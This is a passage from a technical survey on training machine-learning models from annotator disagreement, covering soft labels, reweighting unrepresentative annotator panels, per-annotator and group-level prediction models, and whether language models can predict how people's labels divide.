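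*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) describes the same effect at each training step. A model gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes a label's score down in proportion to q − p, the model's estimated probability minus the target. If the model currently estimates 40% for "offensive", a target of 0 pushes that label's score down by 0.4, while a target of 0.4 leaves it unchanged.

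Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also prove that a model can learn the shares from one vote at a time. If each pass through the data uses the label of one randomly chosen annotator, four votes in ten in the example give a loss of −log q and six give −log(1 − q), where q is the model's estimate for "offensive". The average of these losses is the soft-label loss. A model trained on every annotator's label, with no record of who gave it, will therefore also move towards the shares.

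### What CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI showed

Two datasets with far more annotators than usual let researchers test these ideas. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs, about 51 per photograph. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 photographs into ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph shows a particular kind of object, but people confuse some of them because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels.

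Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network on the shares and, for comparison, on the usual single labels. Training on shares improved predictions even for other photographs that had one correct label each. On 50,000 photographs from the same collection, it raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a less similar set, in which a zebra counted as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. The networks trained on shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

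*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced a similar dataset for language, called ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 pose the same task as VariErr, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Nie and colleagues chose these items from two existing test sets because only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Since they expected people to disagree, they checked for careless work by mixing in items on which almost everyone agrees, and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of these right.

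The new majority differed from the original majority on 25% of the items from one test set and 32% from the other. One item describes a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench, followed by the sentence "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators thought that the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it did not. On other items, the extra votes only confirmed the split, as when the new annotators divided 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

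Nie and colleagues then had a separate panel of 100 people label a sample of the same items. On a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap, the two panels were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. So the spread of opinion can be stable even though individuals often change their answers to hard questions. The best language models of the time, trained on single labels, were 0.21 to 0.31 away from the human shares. On one of the three parts of the dataset, none beat a baseline that gave every label the same probability. Their accuracy at predicting the majority label fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

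### Results since then

Singh and colleagues compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, a selection of harder CIFAR-10H photographs, and a politeness dataset with about seven annotators per item. On all three, training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55% on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the others. They report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their detailed results show reductions of 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

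Label smoothing makes models less confident without needing extra annotators, by taking some probability from the majority label and spreading it evenly over all the labels. If soft labels helped only by making models less confident, smoothing should work as well. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two methods on ChaosNLI. One test measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty about each item and how much people disagreed on it. The correlation was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing.

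Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item, so a model can't learn from it which items are ambiguous. The strongest setting matched human shares slightly better than soft labels did on the most disputed third of items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

The choice of model matters too. On ChaosNLI, Kohli's model trained on majority labels reached a correlation of 0.49, while Singh and colleagues' model trained on soft labels reached 0.28. Kohli fine-tuned a whole language model that had already learned the task from other data, while Singh and colleagues trained a small network on top of fixed text representations.

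### Other ways to use the spread

In these experiments, the soft label was the only target. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, used it as an auxiliary task, an extra exercise meant to improve performance on the main one. Their network has two outputs that share most of its layers. One predicts the usual single label y and the other predicts the soft label p, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

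L = −log q_y + D(p, r)

Here q_y is the probability the first output gives to the single label, r is the second output, and D measures the gap between r and the annotators' shares. The extra output raised accuracy from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on judging whether a word stem belongs to a word. The improvement remained when Fornaciari and colleagues took the single label from a majority vote of the same annotators, so it did not depend on the soft labels adding votes from a new source. They suggest that training the network to predict the shares as well prevents overconfidence on ambiguous items. They scored only the first output, so their results don't show how well the network predicts the spread.

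Label distribution learning, which Geng and Ji introduced in 2013, is the general task of predicting how much each label describes an example. Some of its methods account for the order of the labels. Suppose every annotator gives a remark 2 on a six-point sarcasm scale. One model puts 10% on 2 and 90% on 3, and another puts 10% on 2 and 90% on 6. Ordinary cross-entropy gives both the same loss, because it depends only on the 10%. An ordinal loss can instead compare cumulative shares, such as the share at 2 or below, with those of the annotators. The differences add up to 0.9 for the first model and 3.6 for the second. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, tried losses of this kind in a competition on learning from disagreement. They considered these losses promising but got better results by prompting large language models.

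Xu and Jurgens describe some newer models that add a loss on each annotator's own label to a loss on the overall share of each label, so that one model learns to predict both.

A model can also predict how much people will disagree without predicting their labels. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. Gurari and Grauman predicted whether at least nine out of ten people would give the same answer to a question about a picture. Raghu and colleagues predicted scores such as the variance of the annotators' labels. They also proved that predicting such a score directly is more accurate than calculating it from a classifier's label probabilities.

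If a share p of people would call a comment offensive, the chance that two random people disagree about it is 2p(1 − p). This is 48% for both p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so it doesn't show whether most people find the comment offensive. It is still enough to decide which cases need a second look. Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts each Reddit moderator's decision on a case and recommends a panel vote when the moderators are likely to disagree. In a simulation with a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset based on one forum's actual rule, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to achieve this.

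### How many annotators a soft label needs

If n randomly chosen people label a comment that a share p of the population finds offensive, the standard error of the soft label is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose 40% of a population would call a comment offensive. The soft label, which is the share of sampled annotators who choose "offensive", then has a standard error of about 0.22 with five randomly chosen annotators, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many annotators. With five, the soft label is exactly 0.4 only 35% of the time. In about 8% of cases nobody chooses "offensive", so the comment looks uncontroversial, and in about 32% a majority of the annotators choose it, even though most of the population would not.

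During training, some of this error averages out, because a model sees many similar examples and the soft labels are too high for some and too low for others. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H by drawing small samples from the votes for each photograph. The cross-entropy between the full votes and the predictions for new photographs was 0.73 for majority labels, 0.59 for soft labels based on five votes, and 0.51 for soft labels based on all the votes. Five votes therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Using the five votes one at a time reduced the cross-entropy slightly further, to 0.56.

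The number of annotators needed also depends on what the predictions are for. In Kohli's experiments, about ten annotators per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the share of people who chose each label. Ranking items by how much people disagree took 20 to 50 annotators per item, because it depends more on the less popular labels, whose shares small panels estimate poorly.

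*Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026) extends the averaging by collecting single answers for a fraction of the items and spreading them to similar items, which gives every item an estimated soft label. This saves a lot of annotation, but it requires people's answers to divide in similar ways on items the program measures as similar.

Averaging doesn't reduce the error in the recorded share for any one test item. If the true share is 40% and five people label the item, even a correct prediction will differ from the recorded share by about 17 percentage points on average.

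### When the annotators do not resemble the population

Adding annotators reduces sampling error but not the bias from recruiting the wrong mix of people. In the ten-annotator example, if the two groups are equally large in the population, the population share is about 57% rather than 40%. Recruiting a hundred annotators in the same seven-to-three mix would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be around 40%.

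Survey researchers correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the idea to training data. Each annotator in group s gets the weight:

w_s = P_s / S_s

P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the annotators. In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for group A and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for group B. The weighted share of "offensive" is (1 × 0.71 + 3 × 1.67)/10, or 57%.

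Their method, PAIR, copies labels instead of applying the weights directly. It multiplies all the weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1 for group A and 2.33 for group B, which rounds to 2, so each label from group B appears twice. The new dataset has seven "offensive" labels out of 13, or 54%. Rounding accounts for the remaining gap.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, with two equally common types of annotator, one more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and one less likely. When the training data contained too few of the first type, the model's probabilities moved away from the actual shares, and the gap grew as the two types became more different. Copying labels from the underrepresented type brought the model back close to one trained on a representative panel. The F1 score, a measure of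 how well a model predicts yes-or-no labels, was almost the same for every panel, so a team that checked only this score would have missed the problem.

The results for hate speech were less clear. Only 17% of the labels were positive, and PAIR didn't improve the predictions overall, although it showed signs of improving them for tweets that annotators disagreed about.

Copying labels also adds no information. If the three annotators from group B happen to be unusual, PAIR counts their unusual views twice. PAIR can correct only for characteristics that the team has recorded and for which population figures exist. The simulated annotators differed in just one way, but real members of group B who label data for money may also differ from the rest of group B.

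### Whether language models can predict the spread

Because collecting many labels per item is expensive, researchers have tested whether large language models can predict the spread without them. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this on posts that might contain hate speech, posts expressing emotions, and chatbot answers of varying helpfulness. They asked a model what proportion of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The stated proportions were closer than the counts to the human proportions in 92.5% of comparisons.

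Ni and colleagues also compared different kinds of reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped models trained on human preferences between answers. On the items that divided annotators most, it brought predictions closer to the human shares in 70% of comparisons. They then tested related models that reason at length and had been rewarded during training for correct answers to problems such as mathematics. These did better than the preference-trained models in only 18% of comparisons on the divided items, but in 62% on a random sample of items. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where a model of each kind gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning of the model rewarded for correct answers relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the preference-trained model's reasoning took account of people's different backgrounds.

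None of these methods was very accurate on the divided items. Between a third and two-thirds of annotators said yes to each item, so always answering 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The language models' errors, averaged over model sizes, were between 19 and 29 points, depending on the dataset and method. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that these items were divided, and always answering 50% would be useless on ordinary items. A much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human-labelled items had errors of 9 to 15 points on four of the five datasets, and 25 points on hate speech.

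Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that long reasoning had a more positive effect. They measured the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each answer on the three ChaosNLI datasets, before and after the models reasoned. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each answer. On one of the datasets, however, the top answer became less accurate for five of the seven models.

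To find out where the improvement came from, Chen and colleagues gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On the same dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in distance from the human shares, while the choice of model reading the text explained 83%. The written reasoning largely determines which answer a model ranks first, but how the model divides its probability among the answers depends mostly on the model itself.

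These two studies are compatible because a reasoning model can improve as it reasons and still predict disagreement less well than a related model. Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after reasoning, while Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. The studies also used different tasks and different methods of extracting predictions. Both tested open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may perform differently.

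Another approach is to predict each annotator's labels separately and combine the results. Ignatev and colleagues gave a language model ten labels from one annotator, asked it to predict how that person would label a new item, and then calculated a soft label from the predictions for all the annotators. This entry came second overall in the 2025 competition. The models still often predicted unanimous answers for items that looked straightforward but had divided people. In one such item, somebody replied "How old are you?" to a post recalling the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and more than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic.

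### Who holds which view

Even a perfect prediction of the population distribution doesn't show who holds which view. The comment rated by ten annotators would have the same soft label of 40% if the four who objected were spread across both groups instead of including everyone in group B.

The shares also don't show whether the same people object to different comments. Suppose 40% of a population finds one comment offensive and 40% finds another offensive. If the same people object to both, 60% object to neither. If nobody objects to both, only 20% object to neither. A model trained on soft labels gets identical targets in the two cases.

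This limits what such a model can do for individual readers. A filter that hides comments when the predicted probability of "offensive" exceeds 50% would show this comment to everyone, including all three members of group B. A 30% threshold would hide it from everyone, including the six members of group A who had no objection. To treat these readers differently, the filter needs a model trained on data that records which annotator gave each label.

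## Predicting what each person would say

A dataset that records who gave each label works like a table with a row for every item and a column for every annotator. Most of its cells are empty. The Gab Hate Corpus, for example, has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 18 annotators, which makes 497,970 cells, but the annotators filled only 86,529 of them. A model of individual judgements learns from the filled cells and can then predict any other, including those for a new post that nobody has labelled. Its training loss adds up the errors over the filled cells:

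L = −Σ log p(y_ij | x_i, j) (summed over every pair in which annotator j labelled item i)

Here x_i is the item, y_ij is the label annotator j gave it, and p is the probability the model assigns to that label for that annotator. The main methods all minimise some version of this loss, but they differ in which parts of the model are specific to each annotator and which are shared.

### From separate models to separate output layers

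*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares three designs on the Gab corpus. All three use the language model BERT as an encoder, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. An output layer then turns these numbers into a probability for each label.

The ensemble design trains a separate copy of the whole model for each annotator, using only that person's labels. The multi-label design has one encoder and one output layer, which gives 18 answers, one per annotator. The multi-task design has one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator. For comparison, Davani and colleagues trained an ordinary model on majority labels.

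| Design | Specific to each annotator | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label model | Nothing | 57.3 | Not reported | 20.5 min |
| Ensemble | A whole model | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 min |
| Multi-label | One output | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 min |
| Multi-task | An output layer | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 min |

F1, scaled here from 0 to 100, combines the share of the model's "hate speech" labels that were correct with the share of hate speech that it found. The three individual designs predicted the majority label by taking a vote among their predictions for all 18 annotators.

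The ensemble did worst on majority labels, probably because each copy of the model learned to process posts from only one person's labels. A shared encoder learns from everyone's labels, which improves its predictions for each person. On a yes-or-no question, the multi-task design can represent exactly the same predictions as the multi-label design, because an output layer with two scores uses only the difference between them. The multi-task design's lead of about 2.5 points therefore probably comes from details of training.

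The second dataset, GoEmotions, consists of Reddit posts that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. The multi-task design outperformed the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. The annotators contributed very unequally, and six had fewer than 100 training labels. Since people marked "fear" on only 1.6% of posts, an output layer trained on 100 labels would have only one or two examples of it. Some output layers had no examples of the emotion they were supposed to detect. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task design did better on four emotions, though by less than a point each time.

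These experiments mainly tested whether modelling individuals helps to predict the majority. Davani and colleagues did not score the majority-label model against individual labels, so their results can't show how much better the new designs predict individuals. They found that the spread of the predicted labels tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But a model they trained to predict disagreement directly did about equally well, so a team that only wants a warning of disagreement doesn't need to model each annotator.

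### Representing annotators as lists of numbers

An annotator embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents one annotator's tendencies. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, built a model called AART around this idea. The encoder turns text i into a list of numbers e_i, and each annotator j has an embedding f_j of the same length. The model adds the two lists and passes the sum to an output layer that all annotators share. Training minimises three terms:

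L = L_CE + λ Σ ‖f_j‖ + α Σ L_C(j, k)

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy over the filled cells. The λ term penalises large embeddings, which keeps annotators with few labels close to the average. The α term compares pairs of annotators who labelled the same text, and pulls their embeddings together if they agreed or pushes them apart if they didn't.

Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with a majority-label model and the multi-task design on three datasets. They scored every model in two ways, shown as pairs of numbers in the table. The first number is the average of the annotators' individual F1 scores, so every annotator counts equally. The second is calculated from all the labels pooled together, so annotators who labelled more count for more.

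| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Majority-label model | Multi-task | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 / 72.0 | 61.9 / 74.2 | 69.7 / 77.4 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 / 60.2 | 57.3 / 66.8 | 59.7 / 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 / 72.0 | 66.6 / 77.7 | 71.1 / 80.0 |

In all three datasets, the multi-task design scored higher than the majority-label model on the second score but lower on the first. Its separate output layers helped with people who had labelled a lot, but for many of the others, predicting the majority label would have been better. AART did better than the majority-label model on both scores, but when every annotator counted equally, its gain was only one to three points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

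Separate output layers become impractical as the number of annotators grows. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) lists a hate speech corpus with 57,980 labels from 7,807 annotators, about seven each. If the encoder produces 768 numbers, an output layer that chooses between two labels needs 1,538, so separate layers for this corpus would need 12 million, or about 200 for every label collected. Annotator embeddings can be much shorter than an output layer, but AART's are 768 numbers long, so its advantage comes more from the shared output layer than from the embeddings' length. The shared layer learns from everyone's labels how differences between annotators affect their answers, and an annotator's own seven labels are needed only to place that person among the others. The penalty on large embeddings has the same effect as partial pooling in latent-truth models.

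Recommender systems work in a similar way. A common method gives every subscriber and every film a list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Mokhberian and colleagues also describe jury learning, in which a developer chooses the people whose predicted votes decide the outcome, as a recommender approach. A simple recommender has no information about a film that nobody has rated, whereas a text model can calculate the numbers for a new comment from its words. The text model has nothing comparable from which to calculate a new annotator's numbers.

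Adding an embedding to the text has a drawback if the shared output layer is a single linear step, as Mokhberian and colleagues' description suggests. Multiplying by the layer's weights W gives:

W(e_i + f_j) = W e_i + W f_j

The last term is the same for every text, so on a yes-or-no question the model ranks all comments in one order of offensiveness and gives each annotator a threshold. That works for people who are stricter or more lenient than average. But suppose Ana objects to swearing and not to jokes about religion, while Ben objects to the jokes and not to swearing. The model would have to rank swearing above the jokes to match Ana and below them to match Ben, so no pair of thresholds fits both. Separate output layers can represent both people, because each layer can weight the text's features differently.

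### Moral judgements by 23 annotators

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) measures how much of the difference between people such thresholds can capture. It uses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets. The labels come from a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. For each foundation, a model has to predict whether a given annotator would say a tweet expresses the virtue, the vice or neither.

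Most tweets have three or four annotators, and "neither" is by far the most common answer. Even for care, the most frequent foundation, only 20% of the labels are a virtue or a vice, and for purity only 9% are. But each annotator labelled more than 5,000 tweets on average, so Ren and colleagues had much more data per person than most crowdsourced datasets provide.

They trained three versions of BERT. The baseline learned from every individual label without information about who gave it. The bias-only version calculated a score for each of the three possible answers to a tweet, then added a number specific to the annotator to each score, which required 69 extra numbers for the 23 annotators. A penalty kept the average of these numbers across annotators close to zero. The linear version reduced the encoder's output to 256 numbers, then passed them to a separate output layer for each annotator,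 with 771 numbers of its own. All the labels for a given tweet went into either the training set or the test set, so the models had to predict familiar annotators' answers to new tweets.

| Foundation | Baseline score | Gain with bias-only version | Gain with linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
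| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. On average across the five foundations, the linear version improved on the baseline by 10.2 points, and the bias-only version by about 4. So about two-fifths of the improvement came from people's general tendency to give some answers more often than others. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the learned numbers with each annotator's label frequencies relative to the overall frequencies, which require no training to calculate.

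The remaining six points required output layers that respond differently to the text. People's tendencies also varied between foundations. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both favoured the vice label for care, but for fairness one favoured "neither" and the other leaned towards virtue. The improvement was largest for purity and authority, two of the three foundations on which the annotators agreed least.

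Some of this improvement may not reflect the annotators' moral outlook. The tweets cover seven topics, and some annotators had no tweets in common with others. An annotator's identity may therefore carry information about which tweets that person was given and how common each label was among them. Ren and colleagues had no data on the annotators' politics or background, so they could not use these to check what the layers had learned.

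They also averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to produce a single label for each tweet. With these averaged predictions, the bias-only version did about as well as a model trained on aggregated labels, while the linear version did substantially worse. The bias-only version has an advantage here because its adjustments roughly cancel out when averaged over all annotators. Ren and colleagues attribute the linear version's poor result to having to predict how annotators would judge tweets on topics they never labelled. In the Gab corpus, by contrast, separate output layers had slightly improved predictions of the majority label.

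### Generating an adapter for each annotator

Another way to go beyond thresholds is to let the annotator's identity change how the model reads the text. An adapter is a small set of numbers that modifies a trained model without changing the original weights. In the most common kind, a layer's weights W become:

W′ = W + BA

A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. A team could train one adapter per annotator, but each would learn from only one person's labels, and each new person would add another adapter. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It takes an annotator's identity and the position of a layer, and returns the A and B for that layer. The annotators share the hypernetwork, and each has only a short embedding of their own.

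For 819 annotators, separate adapters would need about 540 million trainable parameters, while the hypernetwork needs about 6 million. With only six annotators, separate adapters need fewer parameters than the hypernetwork. AART trains about 125 million because it also adjusts the encoder.

Averaged over annotators, the hypernetwork's F1 was 70.2 on the offensive tweets and 73.8 on the toxic ones, against 69.7 and 71.1 for AART. On irony, however, it scored 53.2, below both AART's 59.7 and the majority-label model's 58.6. It also ran about 16 times more slowly than an ordinary classifier, because it has to generate the adapters before it can use them.

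*Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) had already used generated adapters, but to estimate what an expert would say. Its model learns an embedding for every annotator and predicts with the average of them all. Averaging could also give a default prediction for a reader the model has no data on, although it would describe the average annotator rather than that reader.

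### Showing a language model a person's past labels

A large language model can predict an individual's labels without storing anything about that person in its weights. The prompt lists items the person has labelled, with their labels, followed by a new item. In their 2025 competition entry, Ignatev and colleagues included ten labelled items in each prompt, with no further training, and compared two ways of choosing them. One method picked the items most similar to the new one, and the other matched the proportions of each label in the person's full record. The two methods performed similarly. On irony, for instance, GPT-4o got 29.4% of labels wrong with similar items and 30.0% with proportional ones.

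The models picked up personal habits. In one task, annotators rated how closely two questions paraphrased each other on a scale from −5 to 5, and one annotator gave many unrelated pairs a 0 instead of a negative score. The models tended to copy this habit when predicting that person's answers, but never predicted 0 for two other annotators who rarely gave that score.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a model for this kind of prompt and won the competition. Their system, Opt-ICL, uses a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They first trained it on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, all converted to the same prompt format. They then trained it on the target dataset, with each prompt containing labels from only one annotator. The loss counts only the annotator's answers, not the items, so the model learns to predict each answer from the ones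 before it. The model uses the same weights for every annotator, and its only information about each one is the list of past labels in the prompt.

Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On irony, the error rate rose from 28.9% with an average of 16 past labels per prompt to 30.5% with one. On paraphrases, the average error rose from about 1.2 points on the scale with about 35 past labels to 2.2 with one, even though the prompt still included the annotator's number, which the model had seen during training. Leaving out demographic details made little difference.

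This approach gains little on some tasks, such as irony detection. Always choosing the most common label there gives an error rate of 31.6%, less than three percentage points higher than the full system's. Without training on the target dataset, Opt-ICL did no better than this baseline.

Long prompts are slow to process. Predicting the 18,693 irony labels in the test set took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor, or about 4.5 seconds per label, though Sorensen and Choi note that they had not optimised the system for speed. For many annotators, the prompt had room for only a fraction of their labels, which the system picked at random.

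### When each person has given only a few labels

When each person has given only a few labels, a model can easily mistake chance for a personal tendency. Someone who calls three of seven comments offensive may be unusually strict, or may have been given three nasty comments. Several methods deal with this by using data from other annotators to help model each one. *QuMAB* (2025) gives each annotator a learned list of numbers and lets these lists influence one another inside the model, on the grounds that people differ but often share patterns of behaviour.

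*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per cluster. This gave better results than either training on majority labels or training a separate model for each annotator, and it took less compute than the separate models. However, everyone in a cluster gets the same prediction, so the method ignores any remaining differences between its members. For someone who has given only seven labels, the cluster's output can predict their judgements better than a model trained on those seven alone, but this is less likely for someone who has given thousands.

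A few labels can be enough if the model already knows how people tend to differ. Suppose it has learned from earlier annotators that 70% of people are lenient and 30% are strict. On a certain kind of comment, lenient people say "offensive" one time in seven, and strict people nine times in ten. A new reader who calls one such comment offensive has a 73% chance of being strict:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.73

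If the reader says the same about a second comment, the probability rises to 94%, and a third raises it to 99%. A comment that both types judge alike would leave the probability at 30%, so the choice of comments matters as much as their number. The calculation also assumes that the reader belongs to one of the two types. If they judge comments in a way that none of the earlier annotators did, the model will assign a high probability to the wrong type.

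Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, adapt a multi-task model to new annotators using a few labels from each, so a project can include more people on the same budget. They report that this also reduces the differences in how accurately the model predicts each annotator. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines how such differences relate to the number of labels people gave and how much they agreed with others.

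### People who were not in the training data

Most of the scores above are for annotators whose labels were also in the model's training data. Mokhberian and colleagues and the hypernetwork's creators both moved test items into the training set if the annotator would otherwise have been missing from it. This is reasonable for testing how well a model predicts the annotators it was trained on, but most users of a comment filter will not be in its training data.

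In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both situations. They trained Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 147,297 labels in which 2,614 annotators rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. One version received only the text, and another also received the annotator's identification number.

The annotator's number improved predictions on all five tasks when the texts were new but the annotators were known. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested only on new annotators, the number no longer helped, which is unsurprising because the model had never seen those annotators' numbers. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education also helped very little, if at all. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Deng and colleagues, who found that annotator embeddings did no better than the text alone for unseen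 annotators.

Methods that read past labels from a prompt avoid part of this problem, because nothing in the model is tied to a particular person. A new reader could label a dozen comments and get individual predictions without retraining. Sorensen and Choi list this as a potential advantage of Opt-ICL but did not test it.

For a new reader who has not labelled anything, the hypernetwork paper suggests using either the original model, which the method leaves unchanged, or the adapter of the known annotator who most resembles the new reader. It proposes finding that annotator by comparing demographic characteristics. Orlikowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this would work well, since those characteristics barely helped their model predict how a new annotator would judge a text.

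## Predicting what a group would say

Developers may have no labels from a new reader but many from people who resemble that reader. If members of a group tend to judge alike, their labels can stand in for the reader's own. Group predictions are also useful in themselves, for instance to a forum that wants to know whether the people a comment insults would find it offensive. In both cases, the developers have to decide who belongs to the group.

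### Three ways to define a group

Researchers most often define groups by demographics, sorting annotators by the age, gender, race or education they report. These groups have names, and researchers can compare their sizes with population figures. Members of the same group may still judge very differently from one another.

A team can instead group annotators whose past labels agree. This requires no personal information, but the clusters have no names, and the team can't assign a new reader to one until that reader has labelled something.

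The relevant group can also depend on whom the content targets. It would be teenagers for a comment about teenagers, and Muslims for a comment about Muslims.

These definitions can put the same person in different groups. In the ten-annotator example, one of group A's seven members found the comment offensive. If A and B are age groups, that person belongs to group A whatever they answer. If they agree with group B on most other comments too, a clustering program would put them in group B. If the comment mocks nurses and this annotator is the panel's only nurse, they are the only member of the targeted group.

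### One hidden truth per subgroup

NUTMEG, the model that Ivey and colleagues designed, works with any groups the team supplies. Like MACE, it assumes that annotators either try or answer without regard to the item, but it gives each item a separate correct label for every subgroup. It assumes that the labels came about in these steps:

1. For each item i and subgroup k, draw a true label T_ik, with every label equally likely.
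2. For each annotator j who labels the item, decide whether they try. They do so with probability θ_j, which is their reliability.
3. If they try, they give the true label for their own subgroup.
4. If they don't, they draw a label from their personal habits ξ_j.

For an annotator j in subgroup k, the probability of answering a is therefore:

θ_j · [a = T_ik] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a)

This is MACE's formula with a true label for each subgroup instead of a single true label. Fitting the model means finding the reliabilities and habits that maximise the probability of the recorded labels, summed over all the true labels each subgroup might have.

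Suppose each of the ten annotators tries 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random. Each then gives the true label with probability 0.9, so every vote multiplies the odds of its label by 9. A model with a single truth combines all ten votes, and the six-to-four split gives odds of 81 to 1 for "not offensive". It treats all four dissenters as not having tried. NUTMEG counts each subgroup's votes separately. Group B's three votes give odds of 729 to 1 that its true label is "offensive", while group A's six votes to one give odds of 59,049 to 1 for "not offensive".

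NUTMEG assumes that each subgroup has one correct label for each item, whereas earlier models assumed one label per item for everyone, so it still counts the dissenter in group A as careless. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this assumption allows.

If nobody from a subgroup has labelled an item, NUTMEG can find other items with the same estimated labels from the remaining subgroups, and average the missing subgroup's estimates for those items. In the earlier example of 100 comments, group A found 70 inoffensive, and group B objected to 40 of those. If group A finds a new comment inoffensive and nobody from group B has labelled it, NUTMEG estimates a probability of about 57% that group B would object. The estimate would be the same for any such comment, because NUTMEG doesn't use the text.

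### How many labels a small group needs

NUTMEG estimated reliability better than MACE in a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the minority, and 500 items with five labels each. Annotators answered at random between 0% and 25% of the time, depending on the run. NUTMEG also recovered most of both groups' opinions.

NUTMEG was less accurate about the minority than about the majority, mainly because it had less data on the minority. When five annotators are drawn at random from this pool, about a third of items have no annotator from the minority. It also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, so a team that uses it on two groups with nearly identical views may see differences that don't exist.

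In a second simulation, the groups differed on 20% of items and annotators answered at random 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, NUTMEG could recover the minority's opinions with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. For comparison, assuming that the minority always agrees with the majority would be right 80% of the time.

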